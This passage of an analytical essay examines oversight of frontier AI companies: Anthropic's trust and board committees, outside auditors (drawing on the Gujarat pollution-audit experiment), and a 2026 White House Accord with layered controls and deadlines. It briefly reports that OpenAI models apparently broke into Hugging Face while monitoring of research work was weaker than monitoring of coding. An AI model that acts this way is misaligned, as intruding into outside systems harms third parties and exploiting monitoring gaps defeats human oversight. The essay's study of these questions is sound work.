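The trustees elect most of the board, but they do not vote on each new model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing expressly denies them authority over daily management or strategy. They act mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. The company must notify them before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives them time to raise the matter with the directors they elected.

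The claim in Bilanz that the trust can block important decisions is partly misleading, because the trust can often do so only through directors, who must use their own judgment and, in a public benefit corporation, also weigh the shareholders' interests. The main exception is the trust's right, under the Responsible Scaling Policy, to approve or reject a risk report that relies largely on competitors' behaviour.

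Most decisions to release a model begin with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly required them to defer to the board on releases. The board has a safety and risk committee, but in October 2026 its only members were Narasimhan and Liddell. Both are experienced executives whom the trust can replace, and neither is an AI researcher. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, has express power to halt a release, and two of its members are AI specialists.

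Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its membership in October 2026 supports this view, since the trustees had led work in global health, national security, central banking and physics, and the trust had not replaced Christiano with another AI safety specialist. Trustees do not need to know how to test a model to recognise an honest director, but unless they get independent technical advice, they may struggle to tell whether their directors are asking the right questions about those tests.

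No public evidence shows that the trust has ever opposed Anthropic's management. It is not known to have removed a director, rejected a risk report or tried to replace an executive. No trustee is known to have objected publicly when Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026.

In its filing, Anthropic mentions limiting access to Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at hacking, and deciding not to develop image and video generators. According to Ya Libnan, the company presents these as its own choices. They are evidence that the present managers will sometimes give up revenue, but a trust has least to do when managers are already willing to do that.

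The trustees may have influenced such decisions in private, agreed with them, or avoided a fight they expected to lose. The public would eventually learn of a director's removal, especially now that Anthropic is a listed company, but probably not of a warning that persuaded an executive to wait.

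## Outside auditors and the White House Accord

Anthropic's trustees can replace directors and OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but both learn about new models mainly from the companies' own staff. Outside auditors can give them a second source of information. These are firms or research groups that examine a company's tests, records and safeguards and report their findings. In September 2026, six AI companies promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors.

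### What an outside auditor adds

Suppose a chief risk officer complains that her company's test of a model's hacking ability was too easy, and the head of research replies that it was fine. The directors cannot rerun the test, but an outside auditor can repeat it or go through the records, then tell the board who is right. The auditor has no boss or hope of promotion inside the company. An auditor that works for several AI companies may also notice that one skips a test that the others all run.

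Outside auditors can also help internal auditors resist pressure. An internal auditor who is pressed to soften a finding can reply that an outsider will read her files next year.

This help is worth little if the auditor fears losing its client. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace a strict firm with a lenient one, just as a drug company can take its study to a more lenient commercial review board. KPMG faced the same conflict when it investigated Paul Moore's warnings about HBOS, which was its client.

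### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from Gujarat, India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different way of hiring auditors (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, the state had required factories likely to pollute heavily to submit an annual audit. Auditors visited each factory three times a year, measured pollutants in its smoke and wastewater, and sent their report to the state regulator.

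On paper the system was strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. Auditors could lose their certificates for filing false reports, and a factory that filed no report could have its water and electricity cut off.

But the factories chose and paid the auditors. The factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, well below the estimated cost of collecting and analysing the samples. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements they reported.

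The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About half of them, selected at random, came under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
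4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges check a sample of factories under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where a false figure was unlikely to attract attention.

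Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed that a factory met the limit. The new rules cut these false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly under the new ones, so the reform did not succeed merely by attracting more honest firms.

The factories' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to, puts the drop at 28% in its summary, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The worst polluters made nearly all the cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose.

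The regulator's habits probably explain this pattern, because accurate reports put the worst polluters at the greatest risk of severe penalties. The regulator seldom threatened to close a factory that was slightly over the limit. When pollution was more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's power or water more than 70% of the time.

The experiment tested the changes only as a package, and Duflo and colleagues argue that some would fail alone. Paying auditors a fixed fee from a pool would achieve little if factories could still pick a lenient auditor, and so would random assignment if the fee did not cover the cost of sampling. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy pay began, which suggests that accuracy pay had an effect of its own.

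False reporting continued at a lower level even under the new rules. Two years was also too short to learn whether the colleges would eventually collude with the auditors. Gujarat was convinced enough to extend the reform to the whole state in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors at random, and factories pay a fixed fee.

### How far the result applies to AI

An AI company that picks its own auditor gives that auditor a reason to be lenient. Duflo and colleagues believe every market for outside audits has this problem, though they caution that their results may not hold in other industries.

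Measurement is harder in AI. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and a standard way to measure it, so a second reading could expose a false one. There is no comparable limit for a model's ability to deceive people or attack computer networks. If two auditors disagree about a model, one may be dishonest, or they may have tested it differently.

Rechecks would work better on narrower questions. A second auditor could establish whether the company ran every test it listed, tested the same model version it released, and reported all the results. These questions have definite answers, and a company that wanted to hide a danger would have to lie about at least one of them.

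The AI industry also has far fewer companies to audit. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked on the factories in the first year, and a firm that lost one client could look for another. An auditor that offended one of the six companies in the White House agreement might lose a large part of its market. With so few qualified auditors, a random draw could also pick one that had recently advised the company or its main rival.

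An auditor needs time to learn how an AI company trains and tests its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning the same auditor for longer than a year when the work is complicated. AI companies could pay into a common fund, accept an auditor drawn from an approved list for three years, and let a second team repeat some of the work unannounced. The companies could easily afford this, but they would probably resist opening their most valuable secrets to a firm they had not chosen.

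### The four layers of the Accord

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on September 29, 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. By December the White House was listing SpaceX, which Elon Musk also runs, in place of xAI. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes four layers of oversight, which work roughly like this:

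1. Controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, so that it does not break into other systems.
2. An internal team watches over the models and the controls.
3. Internal and outside auditors check whether the first two layers work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports.

The arrangement resembles the Three Lines Model with an outside auditor added. If OpenAI had followed it in the spring of 2026, an auditor might have noticed that the company's software monitored research and testing less closely than coding. Fixing this gap could have exposed the models' behaviour before they reached Hugging Face. But an auditor who came once a year could have missed the whole episode, which lasted less than two months.

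The government announced no way to enforce the Accord. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Trump used the phrase "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Trump also said that the models' complexity made it very hard for someone to get into them, although the Accord depends on auditors doing so.

He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with misuse of AI. He left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive the public and so would be a natural choice if a signatory falsely claimed to have kept its promises. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

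### The deadlines of December 3

The Accord originally had no dates, but on December 3 the six companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The table follows the list in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and adds what each promise leaves open.

| Deadline | What each company promised | What remains open |
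|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Who can overrule or dismiss the team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish, and what makes it independent |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | Which risks the controls must cover |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | When the controls themselves must be fully working |
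| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | What follows if the committee finds a breach |

A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on December 31. The audit itself has no deadline, so the company could release several models before the auditor delivers a first report.

The promise about the board committee is weaker than the others, even though the directors on that committee are best placed to act on an auditor's warning. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, the companies agreed to hire the auditors and committed to the minimum standards, but only "will aim" to have the committee meet.

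The White House wants the controls to monitor models "around critical areas" and keep them from accessing systems in unexpected ways. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that nobody has defined those areas. Faisal also reports that the companies promised plans for cybersecurity and biological risks, which suggests that these are two of the areas. A company could still leave out a danger such as a model that manipulates its users, and an auditor would have no agreed text to cite when objecting to the omission.

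The reported terms set no penalty for missing a deadline. If a company hired nobody by December 31, the White House could criticise it publicly, and the other five companies might complain that they had borne a cost their competitor avoided. Either would cause some embarrassment, but a company about to release a profitable model might accept that.

### The Accord and the seven questions

The board committee and the outside auditor are the two layers furthest from management. Even so, the reported terms give them little protection.

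| | Outside auditor | Independent board committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | The company | Normally the board |
| Who can remove it | The company, with no reported limit | Normally the board |
| Who pays it | The company | The company |
| What it may see | No reported right of access | Reports from the layers below |
| Whether it decides or advises | Reports its findings | Reviews compliance, with no reported power to stop a model |
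| To whom it reports | The board committee | The full board |
| Whether it may publish | No reported right or duty | No reported right or duty |

The reporting line is the best feature, because an auditor who reports to a committee of directors does not need the head of research to pass on bad news. But if the head of research chose the auditor and can decline to renew the contract, the auditor may leave the bad news out of the report.

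Companies could correct this without waiting for a law. At listed US companies, the audit committee hires the firm that audits the accounts, sets its fee and oversees its work. An AI company could give its safety committee the same power over the safety auditor, and could publish the length of the contract and its reasons if it ends the contract early. The company would still pay the auditor, but executives would have less control over which auditor was hired.

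Who sits on the committee would also matter more, and the Accord's reported terms do not define independence. OpenAI could offer its Safety and Security Committee, whose chair may not serve as a director of the company, although one member runs a business that is a major OpenAI customer. Anthropic could offer its safety and risk committee, whose two members in October owed their seats to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so any director who resists him risks losing the seat. Committees at all three companies might count as independent under the Accord, though their members would not be equally free to oppose the chief executive.

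Auditors' route to the government is also weak. Faisal reports that the task force and the companies will communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, instead of separately. That saves time, but an auditor with a serious concern about one company would need its own way to reach officials. Otherwise the warning could stop at a group that represents the companies being audited.

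### How thorough an audit should be

Two companies can both announce that they passed an outside audit even if one auditor spent a week reading documents and the other spent months testing models and questioning engineers. *Frontier AI Auditing*, from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposes four levels of assurance so that outsiders can tell such audits apart. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until 2024, founded the institute.

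At the first level, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. This is close to the best current practice. At the second level, the auditor sees more confidential information, takes less on trust and examines how the whole company manages risk. AVERI considers this a reasonable near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

The upper two levels apply when the company might be actively deceiving the auditor. At the fourth level, verification would be continuous and strong enough to support a treaty between rival countries. Nobody can yet do this reliably for advanced AI, because it would require proving, for instance, that a company has no secret model running in another data centre.

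The levels measure how much confidence an audit justifies, but a company can pass a thorough audit by complying with weak rules. An outside firm reviews Anthropic's compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy. More access would make the firm surer of its findings, but it would still not judge whether the company's decisions were right.

The Accord's reported terms do not require a company's audit to reach any particular level. If each of the six companies announced the level of its first audit, customers and lawmakers could compare the companies, and any company that bought the cheapest audit would have to disclose it.

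### Audits required by law

Illinois has gone further than the Accord. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The audits begin in 2028. California's SB 53, which protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, does not require such audits.

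The Accord's auditors should therefore start at least a year earlier, but the companies' promise is voluntary and they can withdraw from it whenever they like. The Illinois requirement will last until legislators change it or Congress overrides it. The Senate's draft bill on state AI laws could override it before the first audit begins.

The proposed FRONTIER Act would rely on licensed verifiers. Licensing would give someone other than the client power over the auditor, because a firm that approves a dangerous model could lose the right to audit anyone. It would also stop a company from hiring an unqualified firm and calling the result an audit. Under the Accord, each company apparently decides who is qualified.

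Gujarat's experience suggests that requiring audits and licensing auditors is not enough. Before the experiment, its audits were already annual and compulsory, and the regulator could withdraw an auditor's certificate. Auditors still filed false readings, because the factories chose and paid them and hardly anyone checked their work. The regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it reviewed most of them only as a formality. A law on AI audits would also need to address who selects the auditor and who rechecks the results.

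Some critics who call the Accord too weak may be right, but they would also benefit commercially from stricter rules. Compulsory audits would guarantee customers for audit firms, and licensing could keep out their cheaper competitors.

Meta's Oversight Board has a different kind of interest. Its open letter to the people building AI, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), appeared two days after the signing. Members of the board had already proposed that AI companies create similar bodies.

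### The case for starting with promises

The signatories present the Accord as a first step. "The idea is that this isn't the only thing we will ever do," Zuckerberg told reporters after the meeting, as quoted by Duball. He also stressed the need to give the public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI had "very real risks" and that how to deal with them was still under discussion.

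The signatories can fairly argue that no federal law was close. Duball reports that Trump still opposed one and that Congress was deadlocked. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advances in AI had made the proposals in an earlier House report obsolete. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the signatories left open putting the framework into law later. If they had waited for Congress, they might still have had no auditors in 2027.

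There is also a practical reason to try voluntary audits before legislating: nobody has an established method for auditing an advanced model. A law written too early could commit everyone to a poor method, whereas a voluntary audit can change its methods after a few months.

If only one company delays a model for an audit, it may lose customers to a faster rival. That risk is smaller when six companies accept similar checks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the developers as "moving together as one". The signatories could still lose customers to Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese developers, which have not signed.

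Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejects this approach. He told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks. AI companies' record with voluntary promises, such as OpenAI's to its Superalignment team and Anthropic's in its Responsible Scaling Policy, gives his view some support.

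Gujarat's reform provides some support for starting small, since the state tried it on a few hundred factories before adopting it everywhere. But the regulator ran that trial with independent researchers, who compared the new system with the old one and published the embarrassing results. If the six companies keep their auditors' findings private, legislators will learn little from the Accord about what a good audit law should contain.

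Lawsuits may put pressure on the companies sooner than legislation does. In a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, the plaintiffs argue that the models' autonomy does not excuse the company. An auditor's written warning could be damaging evidence in such a case if executives had ignored it. This gives a company a reason to fix the problems its auditor finds, but also to hire an auditor who writes very little down.
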